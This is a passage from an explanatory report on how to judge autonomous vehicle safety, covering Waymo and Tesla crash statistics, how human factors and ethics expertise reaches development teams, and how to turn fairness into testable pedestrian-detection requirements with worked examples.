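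Both benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers. If a team's standard is a careful and competent driver, crash records alone cannot show whether a vehicle meets it, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Waymo compares its vehicles with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. Even a company with a very large road record therefore needs the engineers' tests.

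### A good average and a bad freeway

California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026 after incidents similar to ones in May. The May incidents had already led to a restriction and corrective action, and Waymo had paused its freeway rides and brought them back gradually from late July, as Sataua reported. Waymo had also recalled thousands of robotaxis after some drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

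On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, one over how its vehicles handle closed freeway lanes and one over how they handle junctions where a person directs traffic (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). When Waymo filed them, it was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

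None of this contradicts the 82% reduction. That average excludes freeways, and Waymo said that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they could not have affected a crash rate. Even if there had been crashes, they might have barely changed the average. Waymo's figures imply about 182 injury crashes for its vehicles and about 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance. Ten more at closures would have given road workers good reason to object, but would have lowered the reduction only from 82% to 81%.

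Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said after the IIHS study that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. He is right about rates, since one incident shows almost nothing about how often a fleet injures people. But one incident can show that the car lacks an ability it needs. If a failure such as driving through roadworks returns after a correction, the regulator does not need a crash rate to act on it.

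### When the software changes

Reimer's doubt about Waymo's past record applies to any fleet that gets updates, since an update can fix a known fault and introduce another. Waymo pools the crashes from all its software releases because separating them by release would leave too few miles for each one. Waymo adds that recent miles make up most of the total because its fleet has grown fast.

If a software release drives 30 million miles before it is replaced and nobody dies, the upper bound on its death rate is 10 per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. At Waymo's present rate, a release would have about 20 injury crashes over that distance. A release that was a fifth worse would have about 24, and a difference of four could easily be chance. The team could tell that the new release still had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not that it was worse than the previous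 one.

Waymo replies that it checks every release against acceptance criteria before using it, and then uses the road record to validate this process. This is a good argument, because a process that has produced many safe releases deserves some trust with the next one. The argument is weaker for a fix to a specific fault. Waymo's robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company said that corrective software was running throughout the fleet by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, the federal regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the date Waymo gave, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This suggests that the update did not solve the problem, though it doesn't show that the update made matters worse, because the fleet was growing and almost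 a year had passed.

A team can list every serious failure and rerun the situations that caused them, with variations, before each release. After the release, it can measure how often each failure recurs per encounter, for example per 1,000 stopped school buses, instead of waiting for crashes. For a new setting such as freeways, it should start a separate record and not count miles driven on city streets.

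### Tesla's tenfold advantage

In the figures that the Swedish students took from Tesla's safety report, Autopilot drives ten times as many miles per accident as the average American driver. However, the figures for Autopilot and for the average driver do not measure the same thing.

Drivers have used Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile than in towns, while the national average crash rate covers every kind of road. Crash rates also vary between cities. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers in San Francisco have 2.7 times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Los Angeles, which is one reason Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average.

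Autopilot is also a Level 2 system, so its record reflects the car and driver together. If the driver prevents a crash, the miles still count in Autopilot's favour, and if the driver switches it off in heavy rain, the difficult miles count as manual driving. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that supervision creates its own risks, because it is monotonous and drivers' attention can fade. Remote staff help Waymo's cars, so Waymo's record also describes a whole service, but nobody sits at the wheel ready to brake.

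In its safety reports of those years, Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, while police reports include many milder ones, which makes Teslas look safer by comparison. Another difference works against Tesla. The United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes over 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, or one every 0.54 million miles. That is close to the 0.5 million miles Tesla gave for the average driver. But those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, so the average vehicle was in one every 0.3 million miles, which is the fairer figure to compare with a count of crashed Teslas.

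Hypothetical corrections show how unstable the result is. If human drivers go three times as far between crashes on motorways, Tesla's advantage falls from a factor of 10 to about 3.3. If half of the police-reported crashes are also too mild to set off an airbag, it falls to 1.7. Counting vehicles instead of crashes then brings it back to about 3. None of these corrections removes the human driver's contribution, so even an accurate figure would not show how well the car drives alone.

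For driverless cars, even basic mileage data is scarce. In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies published very limited mileage figures or none, and no national rule required them to publish any.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

None of these methods can prove a claim as broad as "the vehicle is reliable." The table below suggests evidence that three colleagues could reasonably ask for once a team has split that claim into smaller ones. The risk criterion the team has already agreed on determines the pass marks.

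| Claim | Safety engineer | Designer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stays out of closed lanes | Simulated and track tests with many layouts, including closures missing from the map; entries per 1,000 closures met on the road | A trial in which road workers can stop the car with ordinary hand signals | A retest with closures the company did not choose; a report of every entry, with or without a crash |
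| It causes fewer injury crashes than people do on these streets | Rates with confidence intervals, for the same roads and the same kinds of crash | Separate results for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists | Complete crash and mileage data that an outsider can use to repeat the analysis |
| It causes fewer deaths | Hundreds of millions of miles; until then, serious-injury rates and reconstructed fatal crashes | A public statement that admits the evidence on deaths is incomplete | A prompt report of every death, and the power to suspend operation |
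| The new software is no worse than the old | A rerun of all known failures, followed by release to a small part of the fleet | A new user trial if the car's behaviour or messages have changed | Notice of the change, and separate results from before and after it |
| Drivers crash less with an assistance system than without it | A comparison of similar drivers on the same roads, with one definition of a crash | Observation of whether drivers keep watching the road after months of use | Mileage by road type, and all crashes shortly after the system switches off |

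## Getting specialist knowledge into development teams

A designer can ask for a trial with road workers only if someone tells them about the problem of closed lanes while the software can still be changed. Interviews in the car industry suggest that specialists often hear about such design decisions late or not at all. This happens because of how companies organise their work, and it would continue even if everyone meant the same thing by "safe" and "trust".

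Among these specialists, human factors experts have been studied the most. Their knowledge applies to how a vehicle drives, which affects the people in and around it, as well as to the screens and warning sounds people tend to associate with them. Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues (2024), in *Requirements Strategy for Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development*, give the example of requiring the vehicle to move to the edge of its lane when a truck approaches, so that passengers feel comfortable. Human factors knowledge is also relevant to when the vehicle signals a lane change, and to how early it brakes in an emergency, since drivers resent interventions that seem unnecessary. The teams that develop these functions usually have no human factors expert.

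### A problem older than automated driving

Koopman and Wagner (2017), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, listed what a safe automated vehicle requires, from fault-tolerant hardware and resilient machine learning to suitable regulation. They named hard technical problems, such as validating a learned model on inputs unlike its training data. But in their informed judgement, the biggest challenge might be to create one design and deployment process that covers the safety concerns of all these specialties.

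Some evidence already existed from ordinary car development. Liebel, Tichy and colleagues (2016), in *Organisation and communication problems in automotive requirements engineering*, interviewed 15 people at one car manufacturer and one supplier, and then tested their findings with a questionnaire to 31 practitioners. They found seven problems:

- People lack knowledge of the product when they write the early requirements.
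- Engineers who receive a detailed requirement don't know its context.
- Requirements at different levels of detail don't match.
- There are too few channels for communication and feedback.
- Disciplines lack a common understanding.
- Responsibilities are unclear.
- Nobody has enough time to understand requirements early on and maintain them later.

Shared definitions would help with the lack of common understanding and perhaps with the mismatch between levels, but they would not give anyone more time or establish who is responsible for what. The questionnaire confirmed that the problems occur often, but Liebel and colleagues analysed only interview statements about communication and organisation, so the study cannot show whether these problems matter more than technical ones.

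### What agile development took away

Car companies traditionally planned a vehicle in full before they built it. In the V-model, the usual picture of this process, engineers work down one side of the V from the whole vehicle to its smallest parts, then test their way back up the other. Human factors experts did their research before development began and put the results into the requirements specification, where engineers who had never met them could read, for example, how long a driver needs to take back control.

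Agile development works in short cycles, often of two or three weeks. A small team with mixed skills chooses a few tasks, builds something that works, shows it to others and uses their reactions to plan the next cycle. The team is supposed to find out for itself what it needs to know. The advantage is that users can react to a working feature before it is too late to change it. But the large specification loses its central role, so it no longer brings human factors knowledge to people who have no contact with the experts.

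Simply bringing back the old specification would not work well for automated vehicles. A human factors expert at a supplier told Muhammad and colleagues that engineers cannot break requirements down at the start because they do not yet know what the sensors will be able to detect. With the old specification, engineers also often received a requirement without the reason for it, a weakness on Liebel's list. An engineer who doesn't know why a driver needs eight seconds, for example, cannot tell whether seven would be enough.

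### Ten practitioners in Sweden

*Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues, 2024; first presented in 2023) gives the closest look at what happened next. The researchers held 60- to 80-minute interviews with ten professionals from Swedish automotive companies, including Volvo, Autoliv and Veoneer. Five were human factors experts, four were engineers working on automated vehicles and one was both. The researchers had not planned to study agile development, but the interviewees kept bringing it up, so it is less likely that the questions produced the finding.

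Most interviewees reported little or no direct contact between human factors experts and engineers. One expert spoke to engineers "very rarely, unfortunately", and otherwise went through their group leader. Another described the job as "a lot of walking", because it meant visiting people all over the company's premises. An engineer said that a quick call was enough if the right network existed, but that otherwise somebody had to put the two people in the same project.

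The companies also had too few experts in human-machine interaction. One company had tried to place an expert in every team but could not find enough. Teams without one had to supply the knowledge themselves, although most engineers have no training in the field. The experts who did take part worked mainly on the interface and had little say in how the vehicle drove.

User studies are slow and expensive. Probably for that reason, few interviewees mentioned running any, and those who did ran them only for new functions. Suppose a team works in two-week cycles and wants to know how far the car should move over for a truck. A human factors expert needs three weeks to prepare a study, three to recruit drivers, two to run it and two to analyse the results. By then the team has completed five cycles and built the last four on its first guess. The team could have reduced the rework by treating the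 distance as provisional and keeping it easy to change. It could also have started the study earlier. At one company in the later study by Muhammad and colleagues, separate human factors teams sometimes run their own cycles and deliver specifications to the other teams.

Interviewees also lacked a common vocabulary and a way to carry what they had learned into the next project. One expert cited the requirement that the vehicle should never surprise other road users, and admitted that the company was not yet good at managing such requirements. A safety engineer was "not even sure what we mean by these requirements". Better definitions would help, but they would not make user studies faster or increase the number of experts.

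Some of these complaints come from human factors experts, who are likely to think that companies should employ more human factors experts and listen to them more. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, and all ten worked in Sweden. Several also blamed the engineers' mindset, which is hard to check. But an engineering manager in the later study said that the developers always wanted the human factors requirements, while the designers took no part in the joint planning. At that company, having the designers attend the planning meeting would have been a better first step than trying to change anyone's attitude.

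Outside the vehicle industry, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics for *Studying People to Study AI*. They found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than those in sociotechnical and governance research.

### Different words, meanings and interests

Once specialists do meet, they can still fail to work together for several reasons, each of which needs its own remedy. In 2004, Paul Carlile, who studied how companies develop products, distinguished three kinds of barrier: syntactic (different words), semantic (different meanings) and pragmatic (different interests). All three can arise with the rule about approaching trucks. The examples below are invented and assume that traffic drives on the right.

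| Barrier | How it appears | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | The human factors expert writes "comfort margin" and the engineer writes "lateral offset" for the same distance | A short glossary |
| Different meanings | Both want a "comfortable" ride, but the engineer means gentle steering and the expert means that the truck does not feel too close | Concrete cases, a ride in a prototype, or a colleague who knows both fields |
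| Different interests | Moving right brings the car closer to cyclists, and the engineers would have to retest software they had finished | A trade-off that everyone can see and alter, and a person with the authority to decide |

The barriers build on one another, because people cannot negotiate a trade-off until they understand what the others mean. Each barrier needs its own remedy. Engineers will not give up a month's work because they have been given a glossary, for example. Carlile's scheme also assumes that the specialists deal with each other, which they often did not do in the Swedish companies.

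Specialists can cooperate through a boundary object, which several groups recognise as the same thing but use for their own purposes. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989, in a study of a natural history museum in Berkeley. Amateur collectors used maps of California that showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones. Both kinds of map kept the outline of the state, so the two groups could work together without sharing a theory of ecology.

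For a vehicle team, a recorded encounter with a truck could serve the same purpose. The engineer replays it and changes how far the car moves over. The human factors expert adds how uneasy passengers felt at each distance, and the safety engineer adds the gap left for a cyclist. If moving 40 cm to the right halves the number of uneasy passengers but shrinks the gap from 1.5 m to 1.1 m, everyone can see the trade-off. The recording helps with conflicting interests only if each person can change it and see how the change affects the others' concerns, so a finished slide presentation that only its author can change will not work.

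### Can a team leave "trust" undefined?

In *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (October 2025), Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues apply a similar idea to the word "trust". They propose treating it as a boundary concept, a term loose enough for several disciplines to use together without agreeing on a definition. They take the concept from Ilana Löwy's 1992 study of immunology.

In a paper by Tropmann-Frick and colleagues, specialists in computer science, sociology, philosophy and law each give an account of trust, and the accounts conflict. The computer scientists accept that measurable properties capture only part of trust. The philosophers would rather not apply the word "trust" to AI at all. In their view, a machine can disappoint people but not betray them, so people rely on machines and trust the humans who can answer for what the machines do. The group concludes that a unified definition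 is nearly impossible and suggests that the disciplines instead design evaluations and review systems together.

They have not tested the proposal, but it could spare a team a long, unnecessary argument. The philosophers' distinction is also useful in practice. A team that asks whether passengers can trust the car can split the question into whether the car brakes reliably, which is for engineers to determine, and who will be accountable to a passenger if it doesn't, which is for managers and lawyers to decide.

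When a word like "trust" is loosely defined, people can leave a meeting wrongly believing they have agreed. Researchers writing a joint paper can tolerate this, but a development team may not discover the disagreement until it tests the finished car. It therefore seems best to let people use the word loosely in conversation but to state the requirements precisely. A team can do without a shared definition of trust as long as it agrees that every passenger must be able to stop the car, and on how to test this.

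### What the proposed remedies can do

Placing experts in development teams is the most direct remedy for lack of contact, and the Swedish interviewees favoured it. An expert who sits with the engineers hears about a decision before they make it. The obstacle is a shortage of experts. Suppose a company has 40 teams and eight human factors experts. If the experts divide their time equally, each team gets one day a week and will make most of its decisions on the other four, when the expert is away. If only 12 teams work on functions that people in or near the car will notice, the experts could work only with those teams and give each more than three days a week.

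Moving every expert into a team also has a drawback. Muhammad and colleagues note that an expert inside a team may gain influence but deal with only one part of the vehicle, while an expert outside can reach more teams but has less say in their decisions. Someone still has to notice when the braking team and the display team give the passenger contradictory signals.

**Owners for human factors requirements.** In the later study, Muhammad and colleagues asked 13 people from 12 companies around the world about eight propositions. One was that human factors get into the product more reliably if someone clearly owns the requirements. Most interviewees agreed, some were neutral and nobody objected. At one company, one person worked half-time as a user-experience specialist and half-time as product owner, the role that decides what a team works on next. Another company left priorities to the product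 owner and had designers settle the details directly with engineers.

Opinions differed more on whether people in such critical roles need human factors expertise themselves. Most interviewees were positive or neutral, but two disagreed. One of them saw human factors as something everybody could have an opinion on, not as work for a separate group. But if everybody is responsible, each person may assume that someone else has dealt with the problem. A sensible compromise is to let many people contribute but make one person responsible for ensuring that the requirement exists and has been tested.

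These are opinions about what works, and the researchers did not measure whether the vehicles improved. Of the 39 people contacted, 13 took part, and all of them had knowledge of human factors. The propositions were also hard to reject, since few professionals will argue against "clear" ownership. Another proposition was that human factors work should have its own clearly defined stream in relation to other work, and the researchers counted statements from two people who did not want a separate stream as support for it. The study therefore suggests arrangements to try but does not prove that any of them succeeds.

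**Workshops and mixed teams.** Larsson and Jönelid recommended workshops in which people from different backgrounds develop a shared understanding of ethical principles, as well as permanent teams of designers, engineers and ethicists. In a day, a workshop can clear up cases where people use different words for the same thing, and also cases where they use the same word differently if they work on real examples. It does little to resolve conflicting interests unless someone present can change the budget, schedule or design. Participants also return to their usual work afterwards, so a permanent team should have a more lasting effect.

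**Designers at tests.** The two students also wanted designers to take part in testing and troubleshooting, expecting this to teach them about the technology and increase their trust in it. The advice is good, though a designer who watches a car hesitate at a junction may trust it less, with good reason. A better reason to invite designers is that they may notice a confused passenger or a misleading signal while the engineers are watching the braking distance. Designers should also be there when the team chooses the tests, because otherwise they can comment only on situations others selected.

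Larsson and Jönelid go further and advise people to join as many processes as possible, even outside their own tasks. That is hard to do when specialists are scarce, and a designer will learn more from three tests with passengers on board than from being on every mailing list.

Like their interviewees, the two students call for better ethics teaching, and they would start it as early as elementary school. Teaching can give future colleagues some common terms and may help engineers recognise when to call an expert, but it will not help a team that has to release software next month. Engineers who have taken the course still need an expert to call and a manager who allows time for the expert to answer.

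Larsson and Jönelid say plainly that nobody had tested their strategies in the field.

### A workshop with crash investigators and computer scientists

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre brought specialists together in an online workshop on 29 and 30 March 2022, which *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) describes. The Centre's own report lists 36 attendees, 21 of whom were speakers or organisers. Seven of the 15 invited speakers came from outside universities, although Fernández Llorca and colleagues later referred to the workshop's participants as 21 expert academics. Those seven included crash investigators and speakers from a parts manufacturer and the German information security agency.

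The organisers wrote research questions in advance on explainability, cybersecurity and fairness, and sent out background reading. Each talk lasted 30 minutes, including questions. Participants put virtual sticky notes on a shared board with a row for each topic and a column for each talk. At the end of each day, they grouped the questions and worked out possible answers together. The board served as a boundary object because a crash investigator and a computer scientist could each comment on the same talk from their own point of view.

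Participants discussed explainability and cybersecurity intensively but raised fewer questions about fairness, so its row on the board stayed comparatively empty. The organisers concluded that there was a gap in the research literature. They may be right, but the result may also reflect who attended, since most of the talks were about testing, attacks on AI systems, explanation methods or planning software, and only a couple dealt with ethics at any length. A team that sees an empty row on its own board should check whether the topic is unimportant or the team lacks a specialist in it.

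The workshop did not agree on a vocabulary. Kriston and colleagues ended by calling for a common vocabulary for explanations, and noted that explaining a crash requires different categories from those developers use. After the event, the organisers chose six experts to continue the work. This group seems to be the one that agreed on common terms, and it saved time by adopting terms from an earlier publication.

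A development team can copy this order of work by asking many people for problems and then letting a few settle the terms. In one of the talks, the crash investigator Robert Swaim explained why investigators form groups by function and collect facts before they analyse them, and a development team can do the same. If the team first agrees on what the car did, it will spend less time arguing about why the car did it. However, the experts had no car to release, so we can learn little from their success about how a workshop copes with conflicting interests.

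### A fair test of the remedies

Larsson and Jönelid suggested holding a workshop for one team and comparing its views with those of a team that hadn't attended one. That is a good start, but the two teams could differ for many other reasons, and people who have just attended an ethics workshop know which answers the organisers hope to hear. A better test would compare several teams and look at what they do.

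The following design, which nobody has yet tried, uses 12 teams. The researchers match them in six pairs by the kind of function they build, their size, their experience and their access to specialists. A coin toss decides which team in each pair gets the workshop first. The other team attends an ordinary technical workshop of the same length, so that a day away from normal work cannot explain any difference between the two teams. It gets the workshop being tested after the study. Teams in a pair should not share members, or the ideas will spread between them.

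Six pairs of teams are about the minimum. If the workshop makes no difference and there are no ties, the workshop team is equally likely to do better or worse than the other team in each pair. The chance that it does better in all six is then 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. With four pairs the chance is 1 in 16, or about 6%, so even if the workshop team did better in every pair, the evidence would be fairly weak.

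The main measure is how many conflicts a team finds before it starts to design. To make the counts comparable, the researchers can give every team the same written brief for an invented function, in which an outside panel has hidden ten conflicts. One might be a warning that helps the backup driver but startles cyclists. Without a shared brief, a team might report more conflicts because its task was harder, or few because it hadn't looked for them.

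For the team's real project, the researchers record when the team finds each conflict. A team that finds 12 conflicts before writing code and four afterwards has caught 75% of them early. A workshop may encourage people to write down every small disagreement, so the panel should discard trivial entries without knowing which team they came from.

The panel reviews design decisions to see whether the specialists made any difference. Each team keeps a short record of its important decisions, with the options, the reasons and the people consulted. After six months, the panel reads these records with the teams' names removed. It notes where a specialist's knowledge changed the design, whether the team tested the change with users, and whether it later had to reverse the decision. The panel also judges the result against the safety criteria that the company had already set, since a change may not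 improve the design.

Participants should also complete a questionnaire before the workshop, just after it and again six months later. If their answers change but their decisions do not, they have probably just learned which answers are expected. If their decisions improve without any change in their answers, the workshop may have worked simply by introducing them to colleagues they could call. The researchers should record the hours spent and any delays, because a manager will want to know whether the same money would have paid for another human factors expert.

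Companies need to test embedded experts and named owners separately. If a company introduces all the remedies at once and its teams improve, it will not know which ones helped, or which to keep if its budget is cut.

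## Writing requirements that every discipline can check

A specialist's advice affects the finished vehicle only if somebody turns it into a requirement, a written statement of what a system must do or be that others can check. Safety engineers write requirements routinely, but ethicists and designers more often start from a principle such as fairness, which takes several steps to turn into something a team can test a car against. Each step leaves something out, and the people who cared about it may not notice until the car is finished.

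### From fairness to a miss rate

The table follows fairness towards pedestrians through these steps.

| Step | Example | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The vehicle treats all road users fairly | Nothing yet, but nobody can test it |
| Requirement | The car detects children as reliably as adults | Skin tone, wheelchair users, and whether the service reaches poorer districts |
| Measure | The share of pedestrians that the detector misses | How far away they were, and whether the miss mattered |
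| Test | Recordings of 1,000 adults and 200 children | Behaviour that nobody recorded, such as running out between parked cars |

No single test could cover everything people mean by fairness, so any test has to narrow the principle. This does harm when a colleague believes the test still covers all of it. An ethicist who approved the first row and never saw the last will think the company has tested for every kind of unfairness, when it has tested for only one.

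Engineers then have to turn the measure into requirements for the data. A detector learns from images in which human annotators have marked and labelled the objects. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) quotes an engineer who could work out roughly how accurate perception had to be, but not how precise the labels had to be. The software developers had to work that out, and with so many translations "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". Another interviewee asked how anyone could tell whether a dataset covered "enough variety of children".

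### One test result and three objections

Suppose the test in the table gives the following invented result. The detector misses 20 of the 1,000 adults (2%) and 10 of the 200 children (5%), a gap of 3 percentage points. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives:

0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95/200) ≈ 0.03 ± 0.031

The true gap could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 6.1 points. An ethicist concludes that the car protects children less well than adults. A machine learning engineer calls the result inconclusive because the interval includes zero. A safety engineer asks how far away the missed people were.

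The machine learning engineer is right to want more children in the test. But an inconclusive result doesn't rule out a gap, since the interval includes a gap of 6 points. The formula used for that interval is also unreliable with so few misses. Newcombe's method is more reliable with small counts and gives an interval of 0.5 to 7.0 points, which excludes zero, so someone who chooses the method after seeing the data can get either answer.

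A company could also meet a requirement of "no statistically significant gap" by testing fewer children. With 2 misses among 40 children, the miss rate is still 5%, but the usual formula now gives a range of −3.8 to 9.8 percentage points for the gap. That range includes zero, so the gap would not count as statistically significant. A better requirement is that the company show the gap is smaller than a stated limit.

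A limit on the gap between the two groups' miss rates does not fully address the ethicist's objection, because a team could close the gap by making the detector worse at finding adults. If the detector missed 5% of both groups, the car would treat them equally, but nobody would be safer. The requirement should therefore also limit the miss rate for each group.

The answer to the safety engineer's question could reverse the comparison. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 m to stop. If it overlooks a child at 80 m but detects the child at 50 m, it has plenty of room to stop. If all ten missed children were more than 60 m away and five of the missed adults were within 20 m, the adults would be in more danger.

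The team also needs a rule for who counts as a child, because a camera records how tall people look, not how old they are. Suppose four of the ten missed "children" were actually short adults. The detector would then have missed 6 of 196 children (3.1%) and 24 of 1,004 adults (2.4%), and most of the original gap would have come from labeling errors.

A requirement that deals with all of this could read:

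> On dry city streets, at up to 50 km/h, the camera-based detector must detect pedestrians who are in the car's path or heading for it by the time the car is 30 m away, or within 0.3 seconds if they first come into view closer than that. Anyone it detects later counts as missed. The upper 95% limit on the miss rate must be below 1% separately for people under 1.40 m tall and for taller people. The upper 95% limit on the gap between the two rates must be below 0.5 percentage points. The test covers at least 3,000 encounters with each group, half of them at night. The head of perception owns this requirement and reviews it after every retraining.

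These numbers are also invented. A real team would derive them from its agreed risk criterion and name the statistical method in advance. A new detector that missed 6 of 3,000 shorter people and 3 of 3,000 taller ones would pass. The upper confidence limits on the two miss rates are about 0.44% and 0.29% by Wilson's method, and the upper confidence limit on the gap is about 0.34 percentage points by Newcombe's method. The detector still missed twice as many shorter people in this test, so the ethicist may want a stricter limit, but the team would now be debating a specific number.

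A miss rate of 1% would be far too high for the whole car. The invented fleet braked too late only once in 100,000 encounters, yet it injured four pedestrians. One of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees described the usual solution, which is to use several sensors and algorithms that are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. If a camera, a radar and a laser scanner each missed 1% of people independently, all three would miss one person in a million. But a child behind a parked van is hidden from all three, so the misses are not independent and the car as a whole needs its own requirement.

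The test is also hard to carry out. The team cannot send thousands of real children in front of a car, so it would have to rely on recordings, dummies and simulation, each of which has weaknesses.

### Working down from guidelines and up from scenarios

The fairness requirement for one detector was long, and a vehicle has many other components and must satisfy other principles too. Two EU-funded research projects, AI4CCAM and AITHENA, have tried to make writing such requirements systematic. CCAM stands for connected, cooperative and automated mobility.

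AI4CCAM starts from both ends, with European ethics guidelines at the top and driving scenarios, which car engineers already use, at the bottom. Connected Automated Driving's *Methodology for trustworthy AI in CCAM* (2023) describes the first version, and CORDIS's *Trustworthy AI for CCAM*, an entry in the EU's database of research results, lists what the project produced. The work goes roughly as follows:

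1. The team collects the properties that a trustworthy system should have. AI4CCAM took them from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, the draft AI Act and the Joint Research Centre's application of the guidelines to vehicles. Confiance.ai, a research programme on AI in critical systems, supplied further properties to choose from.
2. It divides development into phases and decides which properties to aim for in each.
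3. It describes driving scenarios and gives them two sets of requirements, one for what the system has to do and one for trustworthy AI. The project's methodology has nine such descriptions.
4. It tries the method on one use case before moving on to others. AI4CCAM began with a driver-assistance system that uses AI to perceive the paths of other road users.
5. It defines performance indicators and validation methods for the use cases, then measures the results.

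A team working downwards on the child detector would arrive at "equal protection for children" and look for a scenario where it matters, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van. A team working upwards from that scenario would notice that the van hides short people for longer, which no ethics guideline mentions. The team can't test a principle until it has a scenario for it, and a scenario with no principle attached may mean that the team has overlooked someone's interest.

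The approach suits engineers. Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees already derived requirements from scenarios because they could not specify everything in advance. The approach suits fairness less well, because judging fairness requires comparing many encounters. A car could detect the child in each of nine scenarios and still miss children more often than adults in traffic. The team therefore has to repeat each scenario many times, changing only the pedestrian's height.

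### A checklist without a pass mark

AITHENA gives developers and testers a checklist of questions in four parts, on fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and each is linked to a paragraph with examples or further reading, which a developer who cannot answer can consult before returning to the question. A glossary defines the terms, and each part also lists gaps in current knowledge.

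The checklist doesn't award a pass or a fail, because AITHENA considers that hard to quantify and dependent on the situation. That is reasonable for a tool meant to uncover problems. But two teams could both answer "yes" to a question like "Have you considered bias?", one after testing 3,000 children and the other after a short conversation. A "yes" should therefore lead to a numerical requirement. AITHENA does this in *D5.1 Testing and evaluation methodology for AI-driven CCAM systems*, which derives technical requirements from each use case and defines benchmark scenarios and performance indicators for testing them.

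The checklist describes the state of knowledge between mid-2023 and mid-2024, and AITHENA expects others to develop it further. In their October 2025 summary of the project, Wijbenga and colleagues add that the evaluation should change as a system moves from development into operation. They also note that most fairness research concerns race and gender rather than less obvious biases. Researchers could therefore easily miss a bias against short people.

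Developers then report their findings in a model card, a short document that describes one machine learning model for different readers. Cañas, Nieto and colleagues (2024) designed the card in *A Methodology to Enhance Transparency for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* after extracting the transparency requirements from the AI Act and the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI. They also proposed an "MLOps card" for the tools and infrastructure behind the system. The model card has six sections, shown here with entries for the invented detector.

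| Section of the card | Possible entry | Who will look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Author, contact details, licence, summary | Anyone with a question |
| Model details | Type of network; training recordings, with the share that show children | Machine learning engineers |
| Intended use | City streets at up to 50 km/h; not motorways | Safety engineers |
| Evaluation and performance | 6 of 3,000 shorter people missed, 3 of 3,000 taller people | Machine learning engineers, approval authority |
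| Ethical considerations | Size of the gap and its upper limit; blurred faces in the recordings | Ethicists, lawyers |
| Usage and risks | No tests in snow; parked vans hide children | Engineers who build the detector into a car |

The card lets an ethicist and a machine learning engineer find the same result without reading each other's reports. Wijbenga and colleagues want regulators to require a standard card for every AI system in use. But the developers who write a card are describing their own work, and it covers only one version of one model. A card can state that a detector confuses litter with children, but only a recording of the moment a car stopped can show whether that confusion was the cause. AITHENA's *D3.1 Life cycle management framework for ML models* therefore goes too far when it says the card will help explain why a self-driving car makes one decision rather than another.

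### When the model changes and the text does not

A requirement that is clear when the team approves it may be misleading a year later. Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025 for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*. They use "requirements debt" to mean the build-up of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements. This debt saves effort at first but creates more work later.

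One form of this debt is semantic drift, where a written requirement no longer matches what a retrained model does. Another is a validation backlog, which grows when developers change the software faster than others can check it. New sensors cause similar problems, because a camera with a different range or field of view changes the assumptions behind requirements that nobody has reviewed since. Local rules also cause problems. One engineering manager recalled that Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, used to set the only tests, but that individual countries now adjust them.

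A machine learning engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that any loss in a model's performance has to be "justified by an improvement somewhere else". This rule is sensible because retraining rarely improves everything, but somebody has to decide which losses are acceptable, and an average score can hide them. In the invented example below, the team retrains a detector and tests both versions on the same 10,000 pedestrians.

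| Pedestrians missed | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 adults | 95 (1.0%) | 57 (0.6%) |
| 500 children | 5 (1.0%) | 15 (3.0%) |
| All 10,000 | 100 (1.0%) | 72 (0.7%) |

The overall miss rate falls by more than a quarter while the rate for children triples. If the team checks only the overall rate, it will release the new model and leave a written promise of equal protection in place.

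Saeeda and Abraham blame the difference in speed between AI development and requirements work more than carelessness. They also point to fragmented ownership, late communication and unclear accountability. They recommend a debt register, which lists the checks a team still has to do so that the team doesn't forget them. An entry for the detector might read: "Retrained on 3 March. Test with children not yet repeated. Owner: head of perception. Due before release."

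The study supports the existence of these worries better than it supports the mechanisms. Saeeda and Abraham did not compare any company's documents with the behaviour of its models, so it is unknown how far the two had drifted apart. Some of the quotations also fit poorly. The first one used for semantic drift is about the need to track objects and predict their movement, which doesn't show that a document was out of date. Although Saeeda and Abraham count 13 companies, their list of interviewees has two people each from Volvo and Zenseact, which leaves 11.

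### "Never miss a single pedestrian"

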